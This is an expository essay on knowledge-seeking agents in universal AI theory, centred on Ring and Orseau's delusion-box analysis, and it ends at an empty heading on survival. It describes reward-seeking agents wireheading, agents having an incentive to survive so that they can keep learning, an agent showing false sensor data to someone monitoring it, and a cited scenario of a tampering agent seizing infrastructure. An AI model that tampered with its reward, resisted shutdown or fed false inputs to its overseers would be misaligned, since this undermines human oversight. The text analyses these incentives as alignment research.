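# Knowledge-seeking agents, self-delusion and the drive to survive

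## How universal agents are defined, and what it means to seek knowledge

In the theory of universal artificial intelligence, a knowledge-seeking agent is an idealised decision-maker whose only aim is to learn about the world in which it acts. Most agents in the theory instead receive a numerical reward at every step and choose the actions they expect to bring high rewards. The difference matters most when an agent can tamper with its own inputs. A reward-seeking agent can then give itself the highest reward at every step, whereas a knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from forging an input, because it already knows what the forged input will be.

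In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Muehlhauser (2013) asked Orseau, a computer scientist who did much of the early work on such agents, to explain the difference intuitively. His answer was roughly the one given above. He added that knowledge may be the only non-trivial goal that an agent cannot fake, though he was not fully sure and gave no proof.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau compared a knowledge-seeking agent with three others. They concluded that it would not forge its inputs, and that it would still try to stay alive, because only a working agent can keep learning. They presented these results as "statements" with supporting "arguments", and gave proofs only where they could.

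The conclusion about survival seems odd at first, because the agent's goal concerns a record of learning and doesn't include the agent's survival. Any drive to survive has to come from calculating how much the agent could learn in the future. Whether that drive exists, and how strong it is, depends on exactly what counts as learning and how far ahead the agent looks, so the definitions need some care.

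Universal agents belong to a framework that Marcus Hutter first presented in 2000. Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) give the most recent full account in *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The guiding question, as Aslanides puts it in *AIXIjs*, a website with demonstrations of these agents, is what rational behaviour would be if we assumed as little as possible about the environment and had unlimited computation. Nobody can build a universal agent, since no computer could finish its calculations. Ring and Orseau work with such agents anyway because only an incomputable agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy. If such an agent still does something its designers never intended, the cause must be its goal, its starting beliefs or its situation, rather than too little computation.

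### The exchange between agent and environment

At each step, the agent outputs an action and the environment returns an observation. The full sequence of actions and observations up to a given step is the history. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor commands and network packets and whose observations come from cameras and other sensors. Its history is all the data it has ever sent or received. Leike remarks that a robot's electronics run at discrete frequencies, so dividing time into steps is less artificial than it may look.

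An agent's policy is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to every possible history. An environment is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible observation, based on the history so far and the agent's latest action. The environment is deterministic if one observation always has probability one, and stochastic if chance affects what the agent observes, for instance through sensor noise.

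These definitions don't include a visible state of the world. Much of reinforcement learning assumes that the latest observation contains everything relevant to what happens next, as the position on the board almost does in chess. Universal agents can't rely on this, because a door, for example, might open only if the agent pressed a certain button four hundred steps ago. The agent therefore has to keep the entire history, and Leike points out that no shorter summary would be enough in general.

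A well-known weakness of the set-up is that it places the agent outside the environment, like a person playing against a chess program. Leike calls this the dualistic model and grants that it is often false, since a real machine is part of the world that computes it. This is a problem for questions about survival, because an agent outside the world has no code for the world to damage. But Orseau told Muehlhauser that even such an agent can foresee something like death. A falling anvil might crush its sensors and motors, leaving it unable to learn or act.

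### Belief over every computable world

The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it starts with a list of candidates and gives each a weight, which is its degree of belief that the candidate is the real one. A universal agent's list contains every computable environment, meaning every world whose behaviour a computer program could generate. The theory assumes that the true environment is on the list. Leike considers this a modest assumption because, according to physics, a system of finite volume and energy can hold only a finite amount of information, and he sees no evidence that our universe is incomputable.

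To make a prediction, the agent averages the predictions of all the candidates in proportion to their weights. The result is the mixture, for which the usual symbol is ξ:

ξ(o | h, a) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) · ν(o | h, a)

Here h is the history, a is the action that the agent has just taken, o is a possible next observation, ν runs over the candidate environments, and w(ν | h) is the weight of ν after h. Once the observation arrives, Bayes' rule adjusts every weight:

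new w(ν) = old w(ν) · ν(o | h, a) / ξ(o | h, a)

A candidate gains weight if it gave the observation a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave a lower one. For example, an agent might have only two candidates. In the first, which has weight 0.75, pressing a button always turns on a light. In the second, which has weight 0.25, it does so with probability 0.2. When the agent presses the button, the mixture's probability for the light is 0.75 · 1 + 0.25 · 0.2 = 0.8. If the light comes on, the weights become about 0.94 and 0.06. If it stays off, the first candidate's weight drops permanently to zero and the second's rises to 1.

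The mixture also gives a probability to an entire history, ξ(h), which is the product of its probabilities for each successive observation, with the agent's actions taken as given. When all the candidate worlds are deterministic, each predicts exactly one observation at every step, and a single wrong prediction eliminates it. ξ(h) is then the total starting weight of the worlds that remain, so it falls as the agent rules out worlds.

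The starting weights of a universal agent, called its prior, usually favour simple worlds. A program of n bits contributes a weight of 2 to the power −n to the world it generates. Each additional bit halves that weight, so a program ten bits longer than another contributes about a thousandth as much. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised this scheme for pure prediction, where it is called Solomonoff induction. A program's length, and so its weight, depends on the language (strictly, on the choice of universal Turing machine), and Leike shows that a bad choice can make a reward-maximising agent misbehave drastically.

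### Planning and the horizon

A utility function u gives a number to every history, and the agent plans by expected utility. Ring and Orseau define the plan in three lines, which amount to this:

chosen action = the a with the highest v(h, a)

v(h, a) = Σ_o ξ(o | h, a) · v(h, a, o)

v(h) = γ(t, k) · u(h) + max_a v(h, a)

In the last line, h is any possible history, k is its length, t is the present step, and γ(t, k) is the weight that the agent now gives to utility at step k. (Ring and Orseau use different letters for the mixture and for γ.) The agent lays out every possible future as a branching tree, with a fork for each action and each observation. It scores the histories in the tree, then works backwards from the far end, averaging over the observations with the mixture's probabilities and taking the best branch wherever it has a choice of action. This gives the value of each action available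 now.

The mixture's predictions in this tree depend on the imagined history, so the plan accounts for what the agent will have learned at each point. An agent may open a door now only to see what is behind it and so decide which way to go later. Even a reward maximiser therefore explores when it expects the information to increase its total reward.

The function γ sets the horizon, which is how far ahead the agent counts utility. The simplest choice gives full weight to the next m steps and none to later ones, so the agent is indifferent to anything that happens after that window, including its own destruction. Under geometric discounting, the weight shrinks by a constant factor per step and never reaches zero, so theorists use an effective horizon, the number of steps that covers all but a small fraction of the total weight. With a factor of 0.99 per step and a fraction of one per cent,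 the effective horizon is 459 steps, however old the agent is.

Leike also lists power discounting, in which the weight of step k is k to the power −β and the effective horizon grows with the agent's age. With β = 2 and the same one per cent, the horizon is about 99 times the agent's age, which is some 9,900 steps at step 100 and 99,000 at step 1,000. Two agents with the same goal and beliefs can therefore give very different weight to a distant danger.

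### Four agents with four goals

AIXI, Hutter's original agent, uses reward as its utility. Each observation comes with a reward, and u(h) is the latest reward. AIXI considers all computable environments, gives more weight to those with simpler programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward up to its horizon. But it does not always explore enough to eventually act optimally.

The definition of AIXI does not specify where the reward comes from. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, objected that some "teacher" has to supply it to define the task, so AIXI is not fully autonomous. In the same year, Ring and Orseau instead studied which goals hold up once an agent controls its own inputs. They compared four agents that had the same beliefs and planning and differed only in utility and horizon.

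| Agent | Utility of a history | Weight on future steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | 1 for each step up to m steps ahead, then 0 |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step where the observations meet the goal, which can happen only once; otherwise 0 | Halves with each step of delay |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent correctly predicted the latest observation; otherwise 0 | Same as the reward-seeking agent |
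| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the mixture probability of the history | 1 at the step exactly m steps ahead; 0 at all others |

The reward-seeking agent with the simplicity prior is AIXI. The goal-seeking agent favors reaching its goal early, since each step of delay halves the goal's value. The prediction-seeking agent can use Solomonoff induction to make its predictions and scores a point for each correct one. The knowledge-seeking agent is nearly the opposite, because an observation it was sure of leaves ξ(h) unchanged, while an unlikely one lowers ξ(h) and so raises the agent's utility.

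The horizon of the knowledge-seeking agent also differs from the rest. Its utility already covers everything it has learned since the beginning, so adding up that utility over many steps would count the same discovery again and again. Ring and Orseau have it care about its total knowledge at a single future date, always m steps away. (They also declare that utilities lie between 0 and 1, while minus a probability lies between −1 and 0. Adding one to every value repairs this and changes no decision.)

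For each agent, Ring and Orseau define an informed version that already knows the true environment. It uses the true environment's probabilities when it averages over future observations, but keeps the original agent's utility function. The informed knowledge-seeking agent therefore knows how every experiment will turn out, yet picks the experiments from which an uninformed learner with the original prior would learn the most. Some of the paper's arguments are about these informed agents. Ring and Orseau expect, but do not prove, that the agents that have to learn will come to behave the same way.

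### Three measures of knowledge

Orseau described his agent as "halfway between Solomonoff Induction and AIXI". Solomonoff induction only predicts, while AIXI acts to gain reward. A knowledge-seeking agent acts to find out what it cannot yet predict. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, note that such an agent differs from AIXI only in its utility function, and that it faces no trade-off between exploring and exploiting because its only goal is to explore.

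There are three main ways to write the utility. The square agent uses minus the mixture probability of the history, which is also the measure in the table above:

u(h) = −ξ(h)

The entropy-seeking agent uses minus its logarithm:

u(h) = −log₂ ξ(h)

Both come from Orseau, who introduced them in the 2011 paper and treated them again in its journal version, Orseau (2014), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents*. The information-seeking agent is the work of Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*. Its utility is the information gain, the amount by which an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in:

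u(h) = Ent(w before the observation) − Ent(w after it)

Ent(w) = −Σ_ν w(ν) · log₂ w(ν)

Ent stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is zero when one candidate has all the weight, one bit when two candidates share it equally, and three bits when eight do. The three agents are also known as Square-KSA, Shannon-KSA and KL-KSA, after what each utility becomes on average: a sum of squared probabilities, Claude Shannon's entropy, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

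Although these agents learn without a teacher, they all need a prior. How much an agent learns from an observation depends on what it believed beforehand, so two knowledge-seeking agents with different priors can disagree about which of two experiments is worth doing.

For example, suppose a corridor has three lamps, each permanently on or permanently off, and the agent can look at one lamp at each step. There are eight possible corridors, all deterministic, and the agent initially assigns probability 1/8 to each. It looks at each lamp once, then looks at one of them again.

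| Looks so far | Worlds left | Mixture probability of the history | Square utility | Entropy utility (bits) | Total information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/8 | −1/8 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/8 | −1/8 | 3 | 3 |

Each new lamp halves the number of worlds left, so after three binary observations the probability of the history, ξ(h), is 1/8 and the agent has gained three bits. The fourth look adds nothing by any measure, because the agent already knew what it would see. Each of the three lamps adds one bit on the logarithmic scale, while on the square scale the first adds 1/2, the second 1/4 and the third 1/8. A square agent's utility can never rise above zero, so the most it can still gain is ξ(h), which shrinks as it learns.

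The corridor also shows a quirk of Ring and Orseau's horizon. Suppose the agent cares about its knowledge ten steps from now. It can look at the lamps at once or idle for a while and look later, and the two plans tie because either way it will know everything by the tenth step. If the tie-breaking rule favours idling, the agent idles. Its horizon has then moved one step later, so it faces the same tie again and may never look at all. I don't expect this to be typical, because among all computable environments there is nearly always more to find out, and an idle step usually means learning less by the horizon.

 

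Orseau's proof that the agent explores optimally in the long run covers a particular class of horizon functions.

### Where the measures agree and where they part

The relation between entropy and information gain fits in one line. For the next observation, on average,

expected information gain = Ent(ξ) − Σ_ν w(ν) · Ent(ν)

Ent(ξ) is the agent's total uncertainty about what it will observe. The sum subtracted from it is the noise, meaning the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew which world it was in. Deterministic worlds have no noise, so the sum is zero and expected information gain equals expected entropy. Leike states that the entropy-seeking and information-seeking values therefore coincide for classes of deterministic environments.

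This agreement holds on average but can fail for a single observation. If three deterministic worlds have weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, an observation that rules out the most likely one is worth 2.3 bits of surprise to an entropy-seeking agent. But the two remaining worlds are equally likely, so the agent's uncertainty rises from 0.92 bits to 1 bit, and the information gain, measured as a drop in entropy, is slightly negative. The gain can also be measured as the divergence of the new beliefs from the old, which is never negative, is 2.3 bits here, and has the same average as the drop in entropy.

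The square agent ranks finished histories in the same order as the entropy-seeking agent, since both prefer less probable histories, but it can choose differently between gambles. Suppose ten deterministic worlds are equally likely and the agent has time for one experiment. Experiment A splits the worlds into two groups of five. Experiment B splits them into one group of seven and three groups of one. The expected entropy is 1 bit for A and about 1.36 bits for B, so the entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents choose B. The expected square utility is −0.50 for A and −0.52 for B, so the square agent chooses A. Ring and Orseau describe their square agent as maximising the entropy of its inputs, but this is only approximately true of the utility they wrote down.

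The measures differ much more when outcomes are random. If the agent tosses a coin it knows to be fair, each toss has probability 1/2, so three tosses reduce ξ(h) to 1/8, the same value as after the three lamps. The entropy-seeking agent counts this as three bits, one per toss. But every candidate world predicted the tosses equally well, so their weights haven't changed. The information gain is zero because the agent has learned nothing about which world it is in.

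A second coin is, in the agent's view, equally likely to be fair or two-headed. The mixture gives heads a probability of 3/4, so the entropy of the toss is 0.81 bits. On average, 0.5 bits of that is noise and the remaining 0.31 bits is information about the coin. Offered one toss, an entropy-seeking agent picks the coin it knows to be fair, while an information-seeking agent picks the second coin.

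Orseau told Muehlhauser that his early agent really works only in deterministic environments. He said it might stare at a detuned television forever, taking the noise for information, and conceded that one could well call this a kind of self-delusion. Orseau and colleagues designed the information-seeking agent to fix this problem. Ring and Orseau's paper uses the square knowledge-seeking agent, and its environments are programs that return one definite observation for each sequence of actions, so its argument does not carry over to a noisy world without further work.

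The choice of measure also affects an agent's incentive to survive. A fair coin provides an endless supply of entropy, so an entropy-seeking agent that owns one has a reason to keep tossing it, and therefore to keep existing, up to its horizon. The information-seeking agent gains nothing from tossing the coin. The information it can expect to gain is at most its remaining uncertainty, which in the corridor was three bits at the start and zero after the third look. This assumes that the mixture's probabilities sum to one. Hutter's framework also allows semimeasures, whose probabilities may sum to less than one, and the shortfall can represent the chance that the agent dies.

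### Utility that depends on the history

Universal agents have utilities over histories partly out of necessity. Aslanides and colleagues explain that an agent typically has preferences about states of the world but has to infer those states from its observations. For many goals this is just a practical obstacle. If the goal is to have a certain lamp switched on, anyone who could inspect the world directly would know whether the agent had succeeded.

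Looking directly at the world would not reveal a knowledge-seeking agent's utility. Suppose two agents with the same prior are in identical corridors, with the same lamps on. One looks at the third lamp, then the second, then the first, while the other looks at the first lamp three times. The corridors are still the same, the agents face the same way, and their latest observations are the same. But the agent that looked at all three lamps has gained three bits and has a square utility of −1/8, while the other has gained one bit and has a square utility of −1/2. Their utilities differ because they learned different things along the way, which is what it means for a utility to be history-based.

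In the dualistic model, memory is not part of the environment, so the environment's state contains no trace of the physical difference between the two agents' memories. The definition of state could be broadened to include memory. Leike observes that any environment can be described in terms of states if each entire history counts as its own state, but this keeps little more than the term, since the state is then just the history.

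Two agents in different corridors have the same utility if each has looked at the first two lamps and seen the same thing, even if the third lamp is on in one corridor and off in the other. Their utility depends on the evidence they have collected, not on the true state of the corridor.

Suppose the two agents at the first lamp are about to be destroyed, and the corridor is all there is to learn about. The agent that has seen all three lamps loses no utility, but the agent that kept looking at the first lamp loses the two bits it could still have learned from the other two.

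## The delusion box: why a knowledge seeker declines to fake its inputs

Agents often find ways of scoring well that their designers did not intend. Ring and Orseau give the example of a robot that earns reward for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. Its designers hope it will explore, but it soon discovers that driving in circles works just as well. An agent that controls its own inputs can score well on almost any goal by arranging to observe whatever its utility function scores highly. Ring and Orseau call any mechanism that allows this a delusion box.

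### How the box works

The model splits the agent's surroundings into an inner environment and the box. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action and a program d. The ordinary action goes to the inner environment, which returns a raw observation. The box then runs d on the raw observation and passes the result to the agent:

received observation = d(raw observation)

At the start, d changes nothing. Later, the agent can write a program that alters only the reward, or one that discards the raw observation and outputs a row of zeros.

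Ring and Orseau assume that the inner environment cannot read d, for simplicity and to stress how much control an agent has over its immediate surroundings. So two agents that send the same ordinary actions get the same behaviour from the inner environment, whatever their programs do to the results.

The agent does not know in advance that its actions have two parts. A world with a box is one of the candidate environments it considers, and P(box) is the total weight of the candidates that contain one. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough for P(box) to be as high as each argument needs. For a reward seeker this assumption can fail, because AIXI does not always explore enough and may never find the box, in which case it will never use it.

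*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) presents a later version of the model, in which the rewriting function is part of the environment's state and applies only to the reward. The agent changes the function through ordinary actions, such as altering its reward sensor to always output 1. This is closer to real tampering, which takes effort and tends to have lasting effects. In Ring and Orseau's version, the agent picks a new program at every step and can stop at any time.

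### Three agents that use it

Statement 1 is that the reward-seeking agent will use the box. The argument for it compares the average reward per step of two plans. Here P stands for P(box), and r is the average reward the agent would get in a box world if it left its inputs alone.

If the agent programs the box to output the maximum reward of 1, it gets 1 at every step in the worlds that have a box. In the other worlds its attempt might earn nothing, so

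value of using the box ≥ P · 1 + (1 − P) · 0 = P

If it leaves its inputs alone, it gets r in the box worlds and at most 1 in the others:

value of not using the box ≤ P · r + (1 − P) · 1 = 1 − P(1 − r)

The plan with the box is certainly better once P is greater than 1 − P(1 − r), which rearranges to

P > 1/(2 − r)

An agent that earns 0.5 per step honestly will therefore use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists. An agent that earns 0.9 per step may need to be about 91 per cent sure, because it has less to gain. As the honest reward r approaches 1, the threshold approaches certainty.

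These figures are upper limits because they assume the worst case for the box, in which a failed attempt earns nothing and honest behaviour in a world without a box earns the maximum. If a failed attempt instead loses nothing, both plans earn the same amount where there is no box. The plan with the box is then better by P(1 − r), which is positive however small P is, so the agent should try the box as soon as it thinks of it.

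Researchers call this behaviour wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centres of their brains. Bill Hibbard considers the box a precise analogue of those experiments for reward-seeking agents (*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, 2013). Aslanides describes wireheading as "almost by definition" the most rational course for an agent that wants to maximise reward. Statement 1 is the best supported of the four because the inequality is simple and the only large assumption is that the agent comes to believe in the box.

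Statement 2 is that the goal-seeking agent will use the box too. Its goal is a condition on its observations, so a forged sequence that meets the condition counts as success. Let n be the length of the shortest such sequence and l the number of steps the agent needs to reach the goal honestly. Each step of delay halves the value of the goal, so forging is worth at least P · 2⁻ⁿ and honest work is worth 2⁻ˡ. The agent forges once P exceeds 2ⁿ⁻ˡ. If three observations would satisfy the goal and honest work takes ten steps, the threshold is 1/128, less than one per cent. It is this low because the agent discounts delay steeply and forging saves seven steps. If forging saved only one step, P would have to exceed one half, and if it saved none, the agent would have no reason to forge.

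The prediction-seeking agent in Statement 3 scores a point for every correct prediction. In a deterministic world, each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, so the number of errors the agent makes before it has learned a world is roughly the negative logarithm of that world's starting weight. Suppose the box worlds together start with a weight of 1/8, and the true world, one of them, comes from a program 1,000 bits long. The agent needs about three errors to learn that it has a box and perhaps a thousand to learn everything about the world behind it. Once box worlds hold more than half of the remaining weight, the agent programs the box to output something trivial, such as endless zeros, and avoids the other errors.

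The three agents lose different amounts of information about the world when they use the box. The reward seeker has to overwrite only its reward, so it can still receive accurate information about everything else. Ring and Orseau compare it with a human drug user who keeps all his faculties. The goal seeker and the prediction seeker have to replace their observations, which blinds them to the world.

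### The argument for the knowledge seeker

Statement 4 reads: "The optimal knowledge-seeking agent [...] will not consistently use the delusion box." Ring and Orseau describe the argument as essentially the reverse of the one for the prediction seeker. The knowledge seeker's utility is minus the mixture probability of its history, so it seeks to rule out as much of the mixture's weight as it can. Forged observations can reveal that the agent has a box, but it needs raw observations to work out which of the box worlds it is in.

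In the corridor with three lamps, suppose the agent thinks there is a one in four chance that it has a box, and considers all eight corridors equally likely. It programs the box to output a blank, which no lamp ever produces. If the blank appears, it rules out every world without a box, and the probability of the history falls from 1 to 1/4. More blanks leave it at 1/4. If the agent then stops forging and looks at the three lamps, the probability falls to 1/8, then 1/16, then 1/32. This raises the agent's utility from −1/4 to −1/32, which it could not have achieved with the box.

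The argument is plausible, but it doesn't fully support the paper's conclusion. "Optimal" here refers to the informed agent, and Ring and Orseau only expect the learning agent to behave similarly. But in their discussion, they state without qualification that the learning agent will avoid constant use of the box.

The word "consistently" also allows a good deal of faking. If the agent has ten steps until its horizon and three lamps left to look at, it can spend seven steps watching fake observations and lose nothing, just as it could spend them idling.

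The claim that forged observations cannot narrow down the box worlds has a further gap. It is true if every possible box runs a program in the same way. But the computable worlds include boxes that fail on long programs and boxes that work only on every second step, so an agent can learn something by watching its own forgeries come out wrong. The argument also assumes that using the box blocks information from the inner environment, although some programs block none of it.

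### A tighter version

The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives a firmer argument for the information-seeking agent. It states that processing data cannot increase the information the data contains about its source. A blurred photograph may be easier to look at than the original, but someone who could study the original perfectly would learn nothing more about the scene from the blurred copy.

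*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) gives the agent's value in the form that the derivation needs:

value = Σ_ν w(ν | h) · Σ_e ν(e | h) · log₂ [ν(e | h) / ξ(e | h)]

Here e runs over the possible sequences of future observations, given the agent's actions, and the mixture's probabilities are scaled to sum to one. Each candidate world contributes the divergence between its own predictions and the mixture's. The total is the mutual information, I, between the unknown world and the observations.

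Let W be the unknown world, X the raw observation and Y = d(X) the observation that the agent receives. Fix the ordinary action, and suppose the agent already knows that it has a box and how the box works. The program then treats X in the same way in every candidate world, and because the inner environment cannot read the program, the probabilities of X do not depend on it. Anyone who has X can compute Y, so having both is worth no more than having X:

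I(W; X) = I(W; X and Y)

The chain rule for information splits the right-hand side into what Y reveals and what X would still add:

I(W; X) = I(W; Y) + I(W; X | Y)

Because the last term cannot be negative, I(W; Y) is at most I(W; X), so no program can raise the agent's expected information gain. This also holds for programs that use random numbers, provided the numbers are independent of which world is true.

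The following table applies this to a lamp the agent has not yet looked at, which is equally likely to be on or off. Figures are in bits.

| Program in the box | Entropy of the received observation | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the observation alone | 1 | 1 |
| Swap "on" and "off" | 1 | 1 |
| Always report "on" | 0 | 0 |
| Report "on" if the lamp is on, otherwise toss a coin | 0.81 | 0.31 |
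| Ignore the lamp and toss a coin | 1 | 0 |

The result extends from one step to a whole plan. If one agent follows a plan that uses the box over the next ten steps, a second agent could leave its inputs alone, compute what the program would have produced, and send the inner environment the same ordinary actions. The inner environment would respond to both agents in the same way, so the second would know everything the first knows and have the raw data as well. (If the program uses random numbers, the second agent can fix the most favourable list of them in advance.) For every plan with the box, there is therefore a plan without it that brings at least as much information by the end of the ten steps.

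A similar result holds for the square agent in Ring and Orseau's paper, as long as the program is deterministic. Such a program can merge two raw histories into one, as "always report on" does, but it cannot split one into two. The probability of a rewritten history is the sum of the probabilities of the raw histories that produce it, so it is never lower than the probability of the raw history that occurred. A knowledge seeker whose utility is the negative of its history's probability cannot gain by rewriting that history, whether or not it already knows the true world. So for a known box and a deterministic program, the step from the informed agent to the learning agent no longer depends on expectation.

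### What the derivation leaves open

An agent that isn't sure whether it has a box can find out by trying it. Suppose it knows that a lamp is on, and programs the box to report "off". It will see "off" only if the box exists. The test yields one bit of information if the agent thought the chances were even, and 0.47 bits if it gave the box one chance in ten. If observations can hold more than the state of a lamp, the agent can run the test without losing other information. It programs the box to add a small mark to each observation and leave the rest alone, then looks at a new lamp and checks for the mark at the same time.

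Once the agent has its answer, it learns nothing by repeating the test. Boxes that fail in unusual ways may justify more tests, but the agent tends to have less to learn from them as it rules out the simpler possibilities.

A reward seeker also has a reason to experiment, but the consequences are different. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that cannot tell whether its reward comes from satisfying its operators or from whatever number someone enters at a keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from tampering once to find out, because it could then adjust its strategy. If the reward is the number entered, the new strategy is to control the keyboard permanently, which the paper suggests could require taking over all existing infrastructure. The paper's alternative is an agent that judges each plan by the worst of several plausible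 world models. This agent would not tamper even once, because tampering has a low value under one of those models. A knowledge seeker benefits only from learning the result of the experiment, so a successful test gives it no reason to keep forging its inputs.

Another limit is that the inequality shows only that rewriting cannot help, not that it always hurts. If the program swaps "on" and "off", the agent can swap them back and lose nothing. The same is true of any reversible scrambling, including a cipher applied to every image from a robot's camera. An engineer reading the robot's inputs would see gibberish, but the agent would learn as much as before. Ring and Orseau's agents break ties by taking the first action in dictionary order. If a scrambling program comes before the program that does nothing, a knowledge seeker may use the box at every step, which Statement 4 appears to rule out.

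The agent is also free to discard input that would teach it nothing new. After it has looked at a lamp that never changes, it can replace the lamp's image with any picture it chooses. So a knowledge seeker avoids destroying information it could still use, but it doesn't need all its inputs to be accurate. Someone monitoring the agent through its sensors could therefore see a false picture.

The inequality also depends on the assumption that the inner environment cannot read the program. If a guard opened a locked door whenever the agent blinded itself, the agent could learn what was behind the door by blinding itself. The program would then affect the world as well as the data, so the inequality would not apply.

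### A box that emits random bits

The agent can normally predict the output of a program it wrote itself. Even a pseudorandom number generator, whose output looks random to a person, is predictable to an agent that knows the code and has unlimited computation. This no longer holds if the program can use a physical source of randomness inside the box, such as electrical noise.

Suppose each observation consists of eight bits, and the agent programs the box to fill all eight at random. Each observation then has eight bits of entropy, the maximum possible. Like the reward seeker that gives itself a reward of 1, the entropy-seeking agent gets the highest possible utility at every step for as long as the box works, while looking at a new lamp would bring it one bit. The square agent also prefers the random box, because a random observation divides the probability of its history by 256 and a lamp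 only halves it.

So Statement 4 fails for the agent it describes if the box can produce real randomness. The argument for it assumed that the agent's program determines the box's output. With a random box, the probability of the history can fall arbitrarily close to zero while the agent learns nothing about the inner environment. Simulated agents later showed the same weakness.

The information-seeking agent gains nothing from the random box, for the same reason it gains nothing from tossing a coin it knows to be fair. The data-processing inequality applies to random programs, and the last row of the table shows the result. Orseau and colleagues proved more generally that this agent does not mistake noise for information.

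A knowledge seeker's resistance to self-delusion depends on which worlds it considers possible. If it considered only deterministic worlds, its expected information gain would equal the entropy of its observations, and it would mistake a stream of random bits for an endlessly detailed world. To avoid this, it must also consider worlds in which the bits are random. Even then, it may watch them for a while before it stops, because at first they could be the start of a pattern.

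### Hibbard's remedy

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard accepts that self-delusion is a serious problem but objects that knowledge-seeking agents have very specialised utility and discount functions. He wants an approach that works for many kinds of agent that people might design, so he suggests computing utility from the agent's model of the world instead of directly from its inputs.

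The agent first infers a model q from its history. The model contains hidden states, such as whether a lamp in another room is on, and the designer defines utility in terms of those states. Since the agent is usually unsure what the hidden states are, it averages over the possibilities:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

Here z is a possible sequence of hidden states, and P(z | h, q) is its probability given the history and the model. The utility is still a function of the history, but the history now serves as evidence about the hidden states. If the agent programs the box to show the lamp on, its model includes the fact that the image is fake, so the image doesn't raise the probability that the lamp is on.

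One example has three true-or-false variables that change at every step according to fixed rules, except that one variable gets the wrong value one per cent of the time. The agent can either observe two of the variables or set both readings itself, and the option to set them is a small delusion box. The agent scores a point whenever its action matches the third variable, which it cannot observe.

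While the agent watches, it can infer the third variable exactly, because that variable always copies the previous value of one it can see. If it forges its readings, errors build up in its picture of the world. After a hundred steps without looking, it would match the third variable only about 66 per cent of the time, and in the long run it would do no better than a coin toss. The agent keeps watching because accurate readings help it to score.

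Hibbard compares this with his own reasons for not becoming a methamphetamine addict. From his model of the world, he predicts that addiction would stop him caring about his health and the people close to him. He cares about both now, so he counts that future as bad.

He acknowledges that the method needs an accurate model, but argues that an agent without one will run into simpler trouble long before wireheading. His example is a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. This is a fair reply about gross errors, but it is less reassuring about a model that is right about almost everything and wrong about whether a particular sensor is reliable. An agent with that model could be very capable and still pursue a false reading.

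### Wanting knowledge and caring about the world

Ring and Orseau explain their results by saying that the other three agents "are not inherently interested in the environment, but only in some inner value", whereas the knowledge seeker is interested in every part of its environment. This description is natural but doesn't quite match the definitions. All four utilities are functions of the history, and the knowledge seeker has no more direct access to the world behind its inputs than the reward seeker does.

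The two utilities treat the agent's own actions differently. The history records the programs that the agent sent to the box. The reward seeker's utility is the latest reward, wherever it came from. The knowledge seeker's utility depends on how probable each observation was given the action before it, and an observation dictated by the agent's own program had a probability of 1. If the history left out the programs, the agent could have the box output a thousand odd-looking digits and count them as a great discovery. Orseau's explanation in Muehlhauser's interview, that the agent already knows what it would introduce, therefore depends on the agent having a record of it.

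The sign of the utility matters as much as whether it concerns knowledge. Orseau noted in the same interview that if "knowledge-seeking" meant learning to predict all possible futures, an agent could succeed by jumping into a trap where every observation is the same. That agent would still delude itself, even though its goal concerns knowledge in some sense.

Hibbard's agent shows that an agent can resist the delusion box without valuing knowledge for its own sake. It observes the world because it needs to know the state of a particular variable. If it cares only about keeping a lamp on, and is certain the lamp will stay on for good, it has no objection to a forged view of everything else. A knowledge seeker in its position would still want to see whatever it had not yet seen.

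The difference between the two kinds of agent is clearer when the box contains something to learn. Suppose a machine can replace the agent's view of the corridor with recordings of a city it has never seen. The recordings provide eight bits of new information per step, the corridor provides one, and the agent doesn't have time to watch both. An information-seeking agent will watch the recordings, while an agent whose utility concerns the corridor will watch the corridor. The data-processing inequality doesn't prevent the information seeker from choosing the recordings, because it did not write them and cannot predict them. It also has no false beliefs, since it knows that it is watching recordings. But it has cut itself off from its immediate surroundings, which is much of what people fear from a delusion box.

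Ring and Orseau say that their agent is interested "especially" in the inner environment because that environment is more complex than the box. If the box were more complex, the agent would prefer the box. The knowledge seeker therefore declines to fake its inputs because it wants knowledge, not because it has any special concern with what lies behind them.

Such a concern would not be a complete protection anyway. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies an agent that tries to maximise its true reward and treats the reward it observes only as evidence. This agent has no incentive to corrupt its reward signal, but the paper finds that it is still not fail-safe, because a Bayesian agent cannot learn without sufficient data. Suppose the sensors in two rooms both show a reward of 1, but one sensor is broken. If nothing the agent can observe shows which one, its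 choice depends on its prior, and it may stay in the wrong room permanently.

A knowledge seeker doesn't face this difficulty, because its utility doesn't depend on a hidden quantity that a broken sensor could measure wrongly. A broken sensor is another feature of the world for it to discover, and if no observation could reveal the fault, the agent loses no utility by failing to find it.

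## Agents whose own code can be changed: the argument about survival

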